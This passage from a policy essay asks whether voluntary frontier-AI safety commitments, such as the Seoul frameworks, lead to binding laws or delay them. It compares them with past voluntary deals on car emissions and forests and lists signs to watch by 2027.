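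Signatories often reply that governments and companies mostly keep these promises. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why this may mean very little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because nobody gains much by cheating, but a deep one gives members more reason to cheat and so needs stronger penalties.

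Suppose ten countries each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. In a shallow agreement, each promises to emit no more than 98. In a deep one, each promises 50, but two cheat and keep emitting 100.

| Agreement | Compliance | Total emissions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 tonnes | – |
| Shallow | 100% | 980 tonnes | 2% |
| Deep | 80% | 600 tonnes | 40% |

The shallow agreement has perfect compliance but achieves only a twentieth as much as the deep one. Cheating could still destroy the deep agreement if the other eight countries responded by abandoning it, which is why Downs, Rocke and Barsoom emphasised enforcement.

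European car rules are a fairly clear case of a voluntary promise delaying binding rules. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Commission accepted the promise and held off legislating, but said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed. The average fell from 186 grams in 1995 to about 163 in 2004, or roughly 2.6 grams a year. Meeting the target would then have required cuts of almost 6 grams a year. The Commission concluded in 2007 that the promise was not enough, and in 2009 the EU set a binding average of 130 grams for 2015, with fines. Carmakers met that target early in official tests, although emissions on the road fell by less.

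The voluntary deal probably delayed European legislation by several years. But it had a numerical target, a deadline, yearly measurements and a threat of legislation, so everyone could see that it was failing and lawmakers could reuse its method. The AI promises mostly lack these features.

Non-binding principles on forests have not led to a global treaty. Governments failed to agree on a treaty at the 1992 Rio summit and issued the principles instead. They later created a UN forum on forests and, in 2007, adopted another non-binding text. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has argued that governments designed the forum to be weak, and that such bodies can serve as decoys that relieve pressure for real action. But countries that opposed a treaty might have blocked it anyway, so the forum may have resulted from the deadlock more than it caused it.

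### What became of the AI promises

Some of the Seoul promises required little new from the leading companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the summit. The deadline seems to have mattered for others. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in early February 2025, just before or as the next summit opened. By March, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

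| Voluntary promise | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Now law in California and New York, and part of the EU's code |
| Report serious incidents | Now law in the EU, California and New York, with different definitions |
| Hold back a model whose risks are too high | Part of the EU's voluntary code, but not of the California or New York laws |
| Give government testers early access | Still voluntary in Britain and the United States |
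| Share safety test results with the US government | President Biden made this compulsory in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

Developers' promises to document their safety practices have largely become law, as the building-block argument predicts, but the promise to stop if risks are unacceptable has not. Under the EU's code, developers should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria. Companies have also loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

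California's law didn't prevent this. A developer must follow its framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law turned the practice of having a framework into a duty but didn't set how strict the framework must be, and critics expect a low baseline to become established this way.

Britain provides the best evidence for crowding out. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it has not introduced the bill. In September a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation, and the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators. When MPs asked Burnham about a bill on 30 November, he indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports. If he waits for the November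 2027 summit, the bill will arrive more than three years after the promise. But it had stalled long before anyone proposed the Compact, so the talks may be an excuse for the delay rather than its cause.

The EU wrote binding rules while its leaders were signing voluntary texts, and California also wrote binding rules. In the United States, the White House and leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in October 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation. Members of Congress have continued to promote binding bills but have not passed any. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have demanded a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

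The absence of the American and Chinese governments from the autumn texts doesn't clearly support either account. Both governments signed the vaguest text, at Bletchley, and neither signed the more specific ones in 2026, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom might have expected. But the American position also changed after an election. Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Trump's has opposed global oversight in general.

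### Evidence that would tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts lead to different predictions about several things that people will be able to observe by the end of 2027. More signatures would be little help in deciding which account is right, because both predict them. Reports that every signatory had complied would also be little help, unless outsiders could tell what the signatories would have done if they hadn't signed.

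| What to watch | If the texts are building blocks | If they crowd out binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI bill | Ministers introduce it before the 2027 summit and use definitions from the talks | Ministers keep giving the talks as a reason to wait |
| The Compact's final text | It has measurable targets, deadlines and consequences for missing them | It repeats the Paris promises |
| Lobbying by signatory companies | They support laws that require what they have promised | They use their promises to argue for exemptions |
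| The next serious incident | Governments use shared definitions to write new duties within months | Governments point to existing declarations as their response |

Companies' lobbying may be the most revealing evidence of whether they intend to keep their promises. A company that does intend to keep a promise loses little when a law requires it, and gains if the law also covers careless rivals. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic endorsed California's bill in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the state's governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request may have been innocent, since it resembles an equivalence decision and would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let a voluntary agreement substitute for a legal duty.

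The standards Britain's institute is due to publish before the Miami summit will give an early sign of what the Compact might contain. If they set a level of risk at which a developer must stop, and name someone other than the developer to measure that risk, the Compact would go further than anything the Paris signatories accepted.
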